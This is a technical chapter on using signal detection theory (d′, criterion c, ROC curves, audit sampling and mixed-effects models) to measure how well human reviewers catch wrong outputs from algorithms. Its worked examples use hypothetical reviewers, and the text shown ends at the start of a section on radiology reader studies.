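Some reviewers watch a stream of outputs for hours. Research on such watches began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers looking for German submarines missed more and more signals as their patrols went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the demands of monitoring for tank crews, describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a simulated radar display. Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. In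 later studies with many kinds of task, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

False alarms also tend to decline during a watch, which suggests that the criterion changes. The chapter concludes that β often rises while d′ holds steady, perhaps because people gradually learn how rare the signals are. It seems that d′ falls only in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to tell from the background, events come quickly, or the observer has to hold something in memory. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for a task that requires continuous responding, in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

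Even the losses of d′ are in dispute. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that false alarms in most vigilance tasks are too rare for a measure of sensitivity to be free of bias. If an observer's false-alarm rate is already zero, raising the threshold can lower only the hit rate, so the computed d′ falls although the observer discriminates as well as before. Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replies that they overlooked important aspects of existing theory. The arithmetic is a good reason to be suspicious of any fall in d′ that comes with hardly any false alarms.

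Attention can also lapse. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, 129 people judged online whether the gap between two markers exceeded a set size. The analysis estimated attention lapses separately from sensitivity (d′) and the criterion, and compared the first four minutes with the last four. It found decisive evidence of more lapses by the end, strong evidence of a more conservative criterion, and only slight evidence of lower sensitivity.

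The ordinary calculation of d′ and c does not account for lapses. If A approved a fifth of the outputs without reading them, the hit rate would drop to 0.40 and the false-alarm rate to 0.04. A's c would rise from 0.82 to 1.00, and d′ would fall from 1.64 to 1.50. Most of this change would look like a shift in A's standard, even though A still applied the old standard to every output A read.

These findings apply more directly to someone who monitors a live system, and can miss an error by looking away, than to a caseworker reviewing a file. Signals in vigilance experiments are usually brief, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, whereas a medical image or a caseworker's file stays open until the reader moves on. Practice with frequent signals may help train either kind of reviewer. The vigilance chapter cites several studies in which people who had practised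 this way did better afterwards, whether signals were then frequent or rare.

### Balakrishnan's objection

Balakrishnan (1998), in *Measures and interpretations of vigilance performance*, objected that almost all the evidence that observers' criterion is high and rises during a watch came from the bias measure β, which depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory. An analysis without those assumptions suggested that the criterion is never biased toward either response, even when signals are rare.

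The test requires the reviewer's confidence as well as the decision. Reviewer A accepts outputs up to a threshold of 0.82, although any evidence above 0 is more typical of wrong outputs than of right ones. Suppose A marks an acceptance as "unsure" whenever the evidence lies between 0.40 and 0.82. Under the model, about 16% of wrong outputs and 6% of right outputs should fall in this range, a ratio of 2.7. For a reviewer with a neutral threshold, the ratio for unsure acceptances would be just below 1.

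In the visual experiments Balakrishnan reported, the ratio for the least confident "no" was close to 1, even when "no" was correct nine times as often as "yes" and people's answers were heavily lopsided. ROC curves drawn from confidence ratings also changed shape with the base rate, whereas under the theory the observer should only move along a fixed curve. Balakrishnan and MacDonald prefer models that predict both results, in which the observer samples evidence over time until there is enough for an answer.

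Mueller and Weidemann replied in 2008 that both thresholds may vary from one decision to the next, and that the one for reporting confidence may vary more. Unsure acceptances would then come from a wide range of the scale rather than a narrow band just below the threshold, and the ratio could be near 1 even though the criterion had moved. Balakrishnan and MacDonald answered that this account allows a ratio near 1 but doesn't explain why one keeps occurring. They also found the same pattern when they used response times instead of confidence ratings.

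Weidemann and Mueller (2008), in *Decision noise may mask criterion shifts*, countered that the ratio doesn't always pass smoothly through 1, and showed several exceptions in another researcher's data. They also reproduced the main pattern using randomly generated response times, slightly more variable for wrong answers, and hit and false-alarm rates consistent with a shifted criterion. They conceded that their assumption about variability was ad hoc, and claimed only that the data are compatible with a movable criterion, without asking readers to accept signal detection theory wholesale.

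Balakrishnan's data don't seem to rule out a threshold shift, though the replies don't prove one either. Neither side disputes that hits and false alarms change with the base rate, so an office can still work out which mix of mistakes does the least harm, even if it's uncertain whether the reviewer reached that mix by moving a threshold. According to Balakrishnan and MacDonald, Mueller and Weidemann themselves pointed out that d′ and β no longer cleanly separate discrimination from bias if thresholds vary this much.

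### A changed threshold or changed evidence?

Researchers often assume that a change in perception must change d′, and that a change in c alone must therefore come from the decision. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) accept signal detection theory but show that this inference fails, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*.

They simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outward and shorter when they point inward. Ten simulated observers judged lines of 5 cm and 7 cm as "short" or "long", always dividing them at a perceived length of 6 cm. The tails changed the perceived length by 13% in one direction or the other. Witt and colleagues report that c changed while d′ did not, although by design nobody's threshold had moved. (Strictly, a shift proportional to length also stretches the gap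 between the two lines and should move d′ somewhat. The argument only needs both lines to shift by about the same amount.)

We measure c as the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, so it changes when either the threshold or the curves move. If both curves slide down by half a standard deviation and the threshold stays put, c rises by 0.5. For Reviewer A, c would go from 0.82 to 1.32, and A would reject 31% of wrong outputs and 1.6% of right ones. A would produce the same record if the curves stayed where they were and the threshold rose by half a standard deviation.

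An office might cause such a slide by attaching a fluent explanation to every output, which makes both right and wrong outputs look more convincing. A reviewer whose standards have slipped may respond to a reminder of the harm misses can do. A reviewer who finds every output more convincing could also compensate by rejecting on weaker evidence, but has no reason to feel lenient, and removing the explanations may be easier. Benk and Miller's finding can also be read both ways. After an AI recommendation, their participants may have needed less evidence to report the theme, or the words may have seemed to fit the theme better.

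Defenders of c can accept all this, because c describes a tendency in the answers, whatever its source. Witt and colleagues themselves say that the theory separates sensitivity from bias well enough, and that finding the source of a bias takes other evidence. They cite an illusion in which two beeps make a single flash look like two. When they compared trials with one beep and trials with two, c differed greatly and d′ hardly at all, yet a range of other experiments had provided convincing evidence that people really see the second flash. Some psychophysicists recommend having people choose among several alternatives instead of judging one stimulus at a time, which makes it easier to separate what they see from how they prefer to answer.

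## The data the analysis needs

An office can compute d′ and c only if it knows which outputs were wrong, including the ones its reviewers accepted. Few offices routinely know this, because accepting an output usually closes the file and nobody has much reason to reopen it.

### What to record

For every output in the analysis, the office needs to know:

- what the reviewer saw,
- what the reviewer decided, before a supervisor or an appeal changed the decision,
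- whether the output was wrong, by a standard that doesn't depend on the reviewer.

It should also keep the identity of the reviewer and of the case, since a fair comparison of reviewers takes both.

Some decisions are neither acceptances nor rejections. A caseworker may pass a flag to a supervisor or leave it undecided, and the analysis needs a rule for counting these cases. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked online in small groups and then judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI. About 16% of the 1,572 judgments were "not sure". The published hit rate counts these as failures to spot an AI, which gives a d′ of 0.12 and a c of 0.54, where a positive c means a lean toward answering "human". Leaving them out barely changes d′ but lowers c to 0.37. An office should choose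 its counting rule before it looks at the results, and publish all the counts.

Each type of case that the office wants to compare must include both wrong and right outputs. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, asked people to flag pay decisions that looked biased. Under the study's rule, an employee deserved a raise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. Each participant judged 256 decisions, of which 64 broke the rule. In the first experiment, all the wrong decisions were either refusals to women or raises for men. No refusal to a man was wrong, so refusals to men had no hit rate. The experimenters therefore couldn't test whether sensitivity depended on the combination of gender and decision, and they changed the design in a later experiment.

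### Checking the accepted outputs

If Reviewer A's office investigates only the 95 outputs that A rejected, it learns that 50 rejections were correct and 45 were not. It still cannot calculate H or F, because the misses and the correct acceptances are all among the 905 outputs that nobody checked. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. It arises whenever the decision under study affects whether anyone checks the case.

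What the office does about the 905 acceptances can change A's figures a great deal.

| Treatment of A's 905 acceptances | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check them all | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Wait for complaints, which expose 10 of the 50 misses, and count the rest as right | 0.83 | 0.05 | 2.63 | 0.35 |
| Check a random fifth and analyse only the outputs with a known truth | 0.83 | 0.21 | 1.78 | −0.08 |
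| Check a random fifth and multiply those counts by five | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Relying on complaints makes A look much more perceptive than A is, because most misses never come to light. Using the random check without the multiplication distorts d′ less, because it shrinks the misses and the correct acceptances by the same factor. However, it badly distorts c. A clearly leans toward approval but appears neutral, because the data contain all of A's rejections and only a fifth of A's acceptances.

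The correction only requires multiplying the number of errors found in the audit by the number of accepted outputs each audited output represents. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes worked it out for diagnostic tests in 1983. Suppose an auditor draws 181 of the 905 accepted outputs at random and finds that 10 are wrong. Each audited output stands for five accepted outputs, so the estimate is 50 misses. With 50 hits, H is 50/(50 + 50), or 0.50.

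The estimate of misses rests on only ten cases, however. A 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong runs from about 2.7% to 9.9%, or 24 to 90 misses. H could therefore be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.67, and d′ from about 1.26 to 2.11. F hardly changes, because a few dozen outputs make little difference to a total of 900.

The auditor can estimate the number of misses more precisely, without checking more outputs, by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the algorithm reports low confidence in 200 of the accepted outputs, and these contain 40 of the 50 misses. If the auditor checks about 90 outputs from this group and 90 from the other 705, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 14 to about 10. Each miss found in the low-confidence group then represents about 2.2 misses, and each one found in the other group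 represents nearly eight. This works only if the auditor knows the chance each output had of being drawn, so an audit of files chosen because they looked odd can't be used to estimate the total number of misses.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Sometimes an auditor can't establish the truth because the reviewer's decision prevented the event that would have revealed it. When a program recommends refusing a loan and the reviewer overturns the refusal, the bank lends the money and finds out whether the borrower repays. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, there is no loan to repay, and the auditor finds only what the reviewer saw in the file. When the program recommends granting a loan, the bank learns the outcome only if the reviewer accepts the recommendation. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

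If Reviewer A's 1,000 outputs were loan refusals, the bank would know that 50 of the 95 applicants whose refusals A overturned had repaid. It would not know how many of the other 905 would have repaid, so on this evidence alone H could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1. If other evidence made the bank confident that between 2% and 15% of the 905 would have repaid, H would lie between 0.27 and 0.73, which is still too wide a range for the bank to conclude much about A.

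The bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants whose refusals A upheld. This is the same audit as before, except that the bank loses money whenever a borrower defaults. With bail or medical treatment, the equivalent experiment may be indefensible. If applications go to reviewers at random, a bank can also learn from loans that its most lenient reviewers approve and the others would have refused, but it learns nothing this way about applicants whom every reviewer refuses.

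The analyst can instead judge the output by a standard that an auditor can apply to the file, such as whether the program followed the bank's lending rules. A's d′ would then measure how well A detects breaches of those rules, which is a different skill from spotting bad predictions. This may be the fairer test, because a borrower who defaults after an unexpected illness was not necessarily a bad risk, and a reviewer could hardly have foreseen the illness.

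Outcomes are even harder to interpret when the reviewer's decision affects them. If a doctor overrules an "all clear" and treats the patient, who then recovers, the treatment may have worked or there may have been nothing to treat.

### When the standard is wrong

Investigators make mistakes too, and even a low error rate can distort the estimates substantially. Suppose the office's investigators mislabel 5% of outputs, wrong and right alike, regardless of what A decided. Of the 100 wrong outputs, 95 get the correct label, but 45 of the 900 right outputs are also labeled wrong. Almost a third of the 140 outputs labeled wrong are therefore actually right. Because A seldom rejects right outputs, A's measured hit rate drops from 0.50 to 0.36. A's d′ falls from 1.64 to 1.25, and c rises from 0.82 to 1.00.

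This problem is much worse when few outputs are wrong. If only 1% were wrong, five in six of the outputs labelled "wrong" would be right, and A's measured d′ would be 0.48. A manager would conclude that A can barely tell right outputs from wrong ones, even though most of A's apparent misses would be right outputs that the investigators had mislabelled.

If the office knows how often its investigators are mistaken, it can correct the measured hit and false-alarm rates. In the example with a 10% error rate, 68% of the outputs labelled "wrong" are actually wrong, so the measured hit rate is 0.68 times the true H plus 0.32 times the true F. The outputs labelled "right" give a second equation of the same kind, and the office can solve the two for H and F. To estimate the investigators' error rate, the office can have a sample investigated much more thoroughly.

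All this assumes that the investigators' mistakes are unrelated to A's, but they are often related. An investigator who reads the same misleading file may well make the same mistake, and one who can see A's decision may defer to it. If the label copied A's decision in one case out of ten, some misses would be counted as correct acceptances and some false alarms as hits, and A's d′ would rise to 1.82. Investigators should therefore not see the reviewer's decision, and where possible they should have evidence that the reviewer lacked.

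### Errors of degree

An output can also be slightly wrong. A program that calculates how much benefit a claimant must repay may be out by €5 or by €5,000, and it seems odd to count these errors equally. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) proposes giving each case a number s between 0 and 1 for the degree to which it is a signal. Its main example is air traffic control. The law defines a conflict as two aircraft within five nautical miles and a set vertical distance of each other, but controllers often act on pairs that are further apart. The paper sets s at 1 for a collision, 0.9 at five miles, 0.5 at ten and almost 0 at twenty.

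When the response is a plain yes or no, the arithmetic is simple. A rejected output counts as s of a hit and 1 − s of a false alarm. An accepted output counts as s of a miss and 1 − s of a correct acceptance. Adding these up over all outputs gives

H = (sum of s over rejected outputs) / (sum of s over all outputs)

F = (sum of 1 − s over rejected outputs) / (sum of 1 − s over all outputs)

and d′ and c follow from H and F in the usual way.

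Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 repayment demands, of which 800 are exact, 100 are slightly wrong (s = 0.2) and 100 are badly wrong (s = 1). The reviewer rejects 40 of the exact demands, 10 of the slightly wrong and 65 of the badly wrong. If any error makes a demand wrong, the reviewer's d′ is 1.33. If only the badly wrong demands count as wrong, it is 1.98. Fuzzy signal detection gives a hit rate (H) of 67/120 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 48/880, for a d′ of 1.75.

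This is a sensible compromise between the two, but it depends on the choice of 0.2. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are partly subjective, and warn that the method can understate the accuracy of a reviewer who has to answer yes or no. An output with an s of 0.6 adds 0.4 of a false alarm if the reviewer rejects it and 0.6 of a miss if the reviewer accepts it, so neither answer counts as fully correct. A reviewer who happens to get more borderline outputs will therefore score lower. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest collecting graded responses, or rounding s to 0 or 1 at a chosen cutoff and repeating the analysis at several cutoffs.

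Using several cutoffs is probably better for a review programme. From the values 1.33 and 1.98, a manager can see that this reviewer is good at catching bad errors but lets small ones pass, which may be what the office wants. The manager can't see this from the blended 1.75, which also no longer has a clear meaning as a distance between two bell curves.

### How many wrong outputs?

Even with perfect labels, a reviewer's d′ is only an estimate. The usual formula for its standard error, which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967, is

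SE(d′) ≈ √{ H(1 − H) / [N₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N₀ φ(z(F))²] }

where N₁ is the number of wrong outputs, N₀ is the number of right ones, and φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x. The part with H is the uncertainty from the wrong outputs, and the part with F is the uncertainty from the right ones. Since c is half the sum of the same two z-scores with the sign changed, its standard error is half that of d′.

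For A, the wrong outputs contribute 0.0157 under the square root and the right ones 0.0050, so the standard error is about 0.14. A 95% confidence interval for A's d′ runs from 1.36 to 1.93. Changing the number of outputs, with A's rates held constant, has these effects:

| Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Standard error of A's d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1,800 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 900 | 0.11 |
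| 20 | 900 | 0.29 |

Adding 100 wrong outputs narrows the interval for A's d′ more than adding 900 right ones. With only 20 wrong outputs, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.2, and adding right outputs barely narrows it, however many are added. Relying on an audit to find misses also makes the estimate less precise. If the office knows about A's misses only through the ten that its auditor found, the standard error of d′ rises from 0.14 to about 0.23, as if A had reviewed 33 wrong outputs with every label known.

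Comparing two estimates takes even more data. Suppose a manager hopes that training will raise the d′ of a reviewer like A by 0.3, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the manager needs about 3,600 outputs before the training and 3,600 after it, including about 360 wrong ones each time. If 1% are wrong, the manager needs about 28,000 outputs each time.

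For someone with A's rates, a test of fixed length would be most precise if about 37% of the outputs were wrong. The office could reach that share by planting known errors, but the higher error rate would change A's hit and false-alarm rates.

Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, compared the formula with exact calculations for an unbiased observer who sees equal numbers of signals and non-signals. Confidence intervals from the formula were quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind and a d′ of up to 2.5. They were less reliable with fewer trials or a higher d′, and Miller recommends computing the interval directly. Tan and Pizlo note in their lecture slides that the formula covers only sampling error and so gives a lower bound on the variability of d′. It leaves out day-to-day changes in a reviewer's performance, such as those caused by tiredness.

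In the pay-decision experiment, a typical participant judged 64 wrong decisions and 192 right ones, so the standard error of that person's d′ is about 0.20. The average d′ across the 247 participants was 1.66, with a standard error of about 0.04. Estimating how well people detect errors on average is therefore much easier than ranking individuals.

### Reviewers who never miss or never reject

When wrong outputs are few, reviewers will often catch all of them or none, and a rate of 0 or 1 has no finite z. Two corrections are common. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, and therefore 1 to each total, for every reviewer. The 1/(2N) rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of outputs used to calculate the rate.

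Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) rules on simulated observers with known values of d′. The log-linear rule's estimates were usually closer to the true value and, in these simulations, always too low. The 1/(2N) rule's estimates could be too high or too low. Both rules were least accurate for observers who gave nearly the same answer every time. For an observer with a d′ of 1 who said "yes" on 95% of the trials without a signal, the 1/(2N) rule's estimates averaged only 0.56 after 100 trials.

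The log-linear rule has become a standard choice, but it can give a positive d′ to a reviewer who accepts every output. If a reviewer accepts all 20 wrong outputs and all 180 right ones, the corrected hit rate is 0.5/21, or 0.024, and the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/181, or 0.003. The z-scores are −1.98 and −2.77, so d′ is 0.79. The hit rate is higher only because the rule adds half an output to each count, and half an output is a larger share of 20 than of 180. The reviewer may never have opened a file, yet appears to have some skill and scores higher than Reviewer B, whose d′ is 0.54.

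The problem shrinks only slowly as the number of outputs grows. Caseworker A, who confirms 200 wrong flags and 800 right ones without reading any of them, still gets a d′ of 0.42. The problem also affects reviewers who reject some outputs. Someone who rejects 1% of outputs at random has a true d′ of 0, but would average 0.42 over many batches of 20 wrong and 180 right outputs. The log-linear rule can therefore overestimate d′ when one class is much larger than the other.

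One solution is to add to each class in proportion to its size. The log-linear rule adds two imaginary outputs, one wrong and one right, and splits each evenly between acceptance and rejection. In a batch with 10% wrong outputs, a proportional rule would instead add 0.2 wrong outputs and 1.8 right ones. Split evenly, these add 0.1 each to the hits and misses, and 0.9 each to the false alarms and correct acceptances. For the reviewer who accepts everything, the corrected hit rate is then 0.1/20.2 and the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.9/181.8. These are equal, so d′ is 0.

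| Reviewer of 20 wrong and 180 right outputs | d′, log-linear | d′, 1/(2N) | d′, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | −0.79 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Rejects all 20 wrong outputs and 9 right ones | 3.60 | 3.60 | 4.18 |
| Rejects 10 wrong outputs and no right ones | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.58 |

The proportional rule correctly handles reviewers who don't discriminate, but it adds so little to the small class that a perfect record on 20 wrong outputs is barely corrected, and d′ rises to 4.18. It is still the better choice for a programme where the main concern is rubber-stamping, although no rule can supply the missing information.

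Unequal classes distort c as well. The sdt-metrics software notes, *Analysis of loglinear_bppd*, show that after the log-linear correction, an observer who classifies ten signals and ten non-signals perfectly has a c of 0. With 14 non-signals instead of ten, c is 0.07. For a reviewer who judges 20 wrong and 180 right outputs perfectly, c is 0.40, which looks like a bias toward approval even though the reviewer made no mistakes.

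*Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task* compares several generalised corrections by mean square error and finds that a "1/N" rule and an adaptive log-linear rule do best. In *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, Brown and White calculated how various corrections affect the distribution of estimates.

Miller shows that dropping reviewers with extreme rates also biases the results. With eight trials of each kind and a true d′ of 2.5, replacing a count of zero with 0.5 gives an average estimate of 2.39, replacing it with 0.0001 gives 4.58, and dropping such cases gives 1.91. The choice among these methods stops mattering at around 50 to 100 trials of each kind for a d′ below 3.

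Because the bias depends on the number of trials, it can also create differences between people with different caseloads. Miller simulated experiments in which everyone had a d′ of 2.56, but half the people had 20 trials of each kind and half had 80. The group with fewer trials came out significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should have produced 2.5%.

### Adding reviewers together

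An office with few wrong outputs per reviewer may add everyone's counts together, but this works badly if the reviewers have different thresholds. Reviewers A and C have nearly the same d′, 1.64 and 1.63, but the d′ from their combined counts is 1.52. Suppose A is instead combined with a colleague who has the same d′ but leans as far toward rejection as A leans toward approval, rejecting 95 of the 100 wrong outputs and 450 of the 900 right ones. Together they reject 72.5% of the wrong outputs and 27.5% of the right ones. Their combined d′ is 1.20, although each has a d′ of 1.64, and their combined c is 0 even though both lean in one direction.

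Pooling can also show sensitivity that none of the reviewers has. Two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, and neither can tell wrong from right. One works on a poor system, where half the outputs are wrong, and rejects half of them at random. The other works on a good system, where 5% are wrong, and rejects 5% at random. Each has a d′ of 0. Together they reject 46% of the wrong outputs and 21% of the right ones, because most of the wrong outputs went to the person who rejects more. The combined d′ is 0.72. This is quite likely to happen, since reviewers tend to reject more when errors are common. It can also happen within one person's record if it combines decisions from before and after a change to the algorithm.

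Computing d′ for each reviewer and averaging the results avoids this distortion, but when each reviewer makes few judgments, the values may depend mostly on the correction used to avoid rates of 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues also computed a d′ for each participant, from only two judgments each. The values averaged −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.70, and they concluded that people were uniformly poor at telling AI teammates from humans. Under the log-linear rule, however, someone who judged one AI and one human can only have a d′ of −1.35, 0 or 1.35, and someone whose two teammates were both human has no hit rate. The pooled d′ of 0.12 is decent evidence that people did badly overall, but two judgments per person are too few to show whether a few of them were good at the task.

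### Regression with reviewers and cases

A regression model can use everyone's decisions at once without pretending that everyone is the same. As Lawrence DeCarlo pointed out in 1998, the equal-variance model is a probit regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers. Let X be +½ for a wrong output and −½ for a right one. Then

P(reject) = Φ(−c + d′·X)

The intercept is −c and the slope is d′. Substituting the two values of X gives the earlier equations for H and F.

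Anything that might change the reviewer's behaviour can be added as a further term. To study the effect of training, let T be 0 before training and 1 after, and add b₁·T + b₂·T·X inside the brackets. The change in d′ is then b₂, and the change in c is −b₁. If the truth labels come from an audit, the audited acceptances need the same weights as in the simple calculation, or the intercept will be wrong.

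The model can also let reviewers and cases vary:

P(reviewer j rejects output i) = Φ(−cⱼ + d′ⱼ·Xᵢ + uᵢ)

In this model, each reviewer j has their own criterion and sensitivity, drawn from a normal distribution across reviewers. The term uᵢ is positive for an output that looks suspicious to everyone and negative for one that looks sound to everyone. Statisticians call this kind of model hierarchical, multilevel or mixed-effects.

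The model estimates each reviewer's d′ from that person's own decisions and from what is typical of the group, giving the group more weight when the reviewer has less data. In an office where d′ averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, one reviewer's own decisions might suggest a d′ of 2.2. If the standard error of that figure is 0.14, the combined estimate is about 2.07. If it is 0.29, as it might be with 20 wrong outputs, the combined estimate is about 1.86. A manager who ranks reviewers by the combined estimates is less likely to reward someone for a lucky run, though an exceptional reviewer will look more ordinary at first.

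The model works with the counts themselves, so there is no need to add half an output to any of them. *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* uses three simulation studies to argue for mixed-effects models over the common practice of estimating each person's parameters separately and then analysing the estimates. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* adds that the common practice gives everyone equal weight, however few decisions they made, and cannot easily include variables that change from case to case, such as how long the person took.

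Free software is available for the analysis. *Estimating multilevel signal detection theory models* (Jakob, Hartmann and Klauer, 2023) describes an R package that translates a signal detection model into a mixed-effects regression and converts the results back into d′ and c. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) builds up the regression step by step.

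Reviewers who never reject anything remain a problem, because we can't tell from their decisions whether they have no ability to detect errors or have plenty and an extremely high threshold. The model relies on the group's average to estimate their d′, so in an office where the average is 1.5, such a reviewer gets a d′ of roughly 1.5 and a very high c. The estimate should come with a wide interval, and a manager who ignores the interval will be as badly misled as by the 0.79. The pay-decision study excluded participants whose d′ was below 0.1 because they might not have engaged with the task. That is reasonable in an online experiment, but an office that did the same would be removing the reviewers it most needs to know about.

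Case effects matter because many reviewers often see the same few errors. If 50 people each review the same 20 wrong and 180 right outputs, they make 1,000 decisions on wrong outputs but see only 20 different errors, which may happen to be easy to spot. If uᵢ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the choice of outputs alone gives the average d′ a standard error of about 0.12, and recruiting more reviewers won't reduce it. To estimate the case effects, the office has to give at least some outputs to several reviewers, because if only one person reviews each output, nobody can tell whether a mistake came from a misleading case or a momentary lapse.

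A d′ from a model with case effects is also on a different scale from the ordinary d′. The ordinary d′ is measured in units of the total spread of the evidence, including differences between cases. The model accounts for those differences separately, in uᵢ, so its d′ is measured in units of the remaining spread. If the case effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, an ordinary d′ of 1.64 corresponds to 1.84 in the model. Dividing the model's d′ by √(1 + 0.5²), or about 1.12, makes it comparable with one from the simple formula.

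## ROC curves for reviewers

An accept-or-reject record leaves out how sure the reviewer was. Two rejections look the same in the office's data even if one output was obviously wrong and the other only slightly suspicious. If reviewers also rate their confidence in each answer, an analyst can draw much more of a reviewer's ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion changes. The analyst can also check whether the two bell curves have the same spread.

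### Several points from one reviewer

Suppose Reviewer A rates each of the 1,000 outputs on a six-step scale, from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right". The first three ratings are rejections and the last three are acceptances. The counts are invented to fit A's record.

| A's rating | Wrong outputs (of 100) | Right outputs (of 900) | H, down to this row | F, down to this row | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
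| Certainly wrong | 22 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.008 | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| Probably wrong | 13 | 12 | 0.35 | 0.021 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| Possibly wrong | 15 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Possibly right | 20 | 73 | 0.70 | 0.131 | 1.65 | 0.30 |
| Probably right | 19 | 185 | 0.89 | 0.337 | 1.65 | −0.40 |
| Certainly right | 11 | 597 | 1 | 1 | – | – |

To get the rates, we add up the counts from the top. If A had rejected only the outputs rated "certainly wrong", A would have caught 22 errors and rejected 7 correct outputs. If A had also rejected the "probably wrong" ones, the totals would be 35 and 19. The third row shows what A actually did. The first five rows give five points on A's ROC curve, each with its own criterion. d′ is almost the same at all five because the counts come from the equal-variance model, but a real reviewer's points would scatter.

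The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the whole curve in one number. In the equal-variance model,

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

The area under a reviewer's ROC curve is given by the earlier formula for how often the reviewer correctly identifies the faulty one of two outputs. It is 0.88 for both A and C and 0.65 for B. A and C are on nearly the same curve, but C is much nearer the lower-left corner, where a reviewer rejects almost nothing. B is on a lower curve.

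An analyst can also measure the area under the curve without assuming bell curves, by joining the points with straight lines. For A's ratings this gives 0.86, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The figure is slightly below 0.88 because the straight lines run below the curve.

With a single point, the loss is much greater. The straight-line area is (1 + H − F)/2, which is 0.73 for A, 0.60 for C and 0.56 for B. By this measure, C looks closer to B than to A, even though C discriminates as well as A. Readers of an AUC in a study of human decisions should check whether it came from ratings or yes-or-no answers.

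A rating scale with more steps gives a curve with more points. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses three collections of mammograms and, for the one with the finest scale, fits a smooth curve to an individual radiologist's ratings. Reviewers can differ in how freely they say "certainly", provided the analyst draws a separate curve for each. Even with ratings, accepted outputs still need checking, because every point on the curve depends on knowing how many of them were wrong.

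### When wrong outputs vary more than right ones

Some errors are glaring and others are nearly invisible, so the evidence may well vary more among wrong outputs than among right ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for right outputs and σ for wrong ones, and the means are μ apart. Then

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ)·z(F)

If we plot z(H) against z(F), the ROC curve becomes a straight line with a slope of 1/σ. The slope is 1 when the spreads are equal. Take a reviewer for whom μ is 1.5 and σ is 1.25, so that

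z(H) = 1.2 + 0.8·z(F)

This reviewer first rejects fairly readily and later becomes more cautious.

| | z(F) | z(H) | F | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| After | −2 | −0.4 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The usual formula gives a d′ of 1.4 before the change and 1.6 after it, but both points are on the same line. The reviewer sees errors no better than before, and only the criterion moved. A manager might wrongly credit a training course with the higher d′. The same problem occurs with the imaginary observer in Stanislaw and Todorov's example.

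The remedy is a measure that takes the slope, s, into account:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

This is the distance between the two means divided by an average of the two standard deviations (the root mean square). The part in square brackets is 1.2 both before and after the change, so d_a is 1.33 both times. When s is 1, d_a is the same as d′. The matching area is

A_z = Φ(d_a/√2)

or 0.83 for this reviewer.

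An analyst can't estimate s from a single pair of rates. The estimate requires at least two points, and preferably a full set of ratings. Software then fits the line by maximum likelihood, because ordinary regression isn't suitable when both coordinates contain sampling error. An office could also get several points by changing its instructions between batches, but it would need a separate batch of outputs for each point. The office should collect the ratings at the error rate its reviewers normally face, since the curves in Balakrishnan's experiments changed shape with the base rate.

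Even when the areas are correct, two reviewers with the same area can catch different shares of the errors at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose one reviewer has the line z(H) = 0.9 + 0.5·z(F), so that the evidence has twice the standard deviation for wrong outputs as for right ones, and the other is an equal-variance reviewer with a d′ of 1.14. Both have an area of 0.79. If each rejects 5% of right outputs, the first catches 53% of the errors and the second 31%. If each rejects half of the right outputs, the first catches 82% and the second 87%. The area averages the hit rate over every possible false-alarm rate, including many that no office would tolerate, so the office should also compare hit rates at the false-alarm rate it can accept.

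### Readers with and without AI

Radiologists have used ROC curves for decades to compare ways of reading images, and now also use them to test AI assistance. In these studies a "reader" is the person who interprets the image, and the signal is normally the disease, not an error by the AI. The usual design is fully crossed, meaning that every reader reads every case both with and without the AI, often several weeks apart so that the reader forgets the cases.

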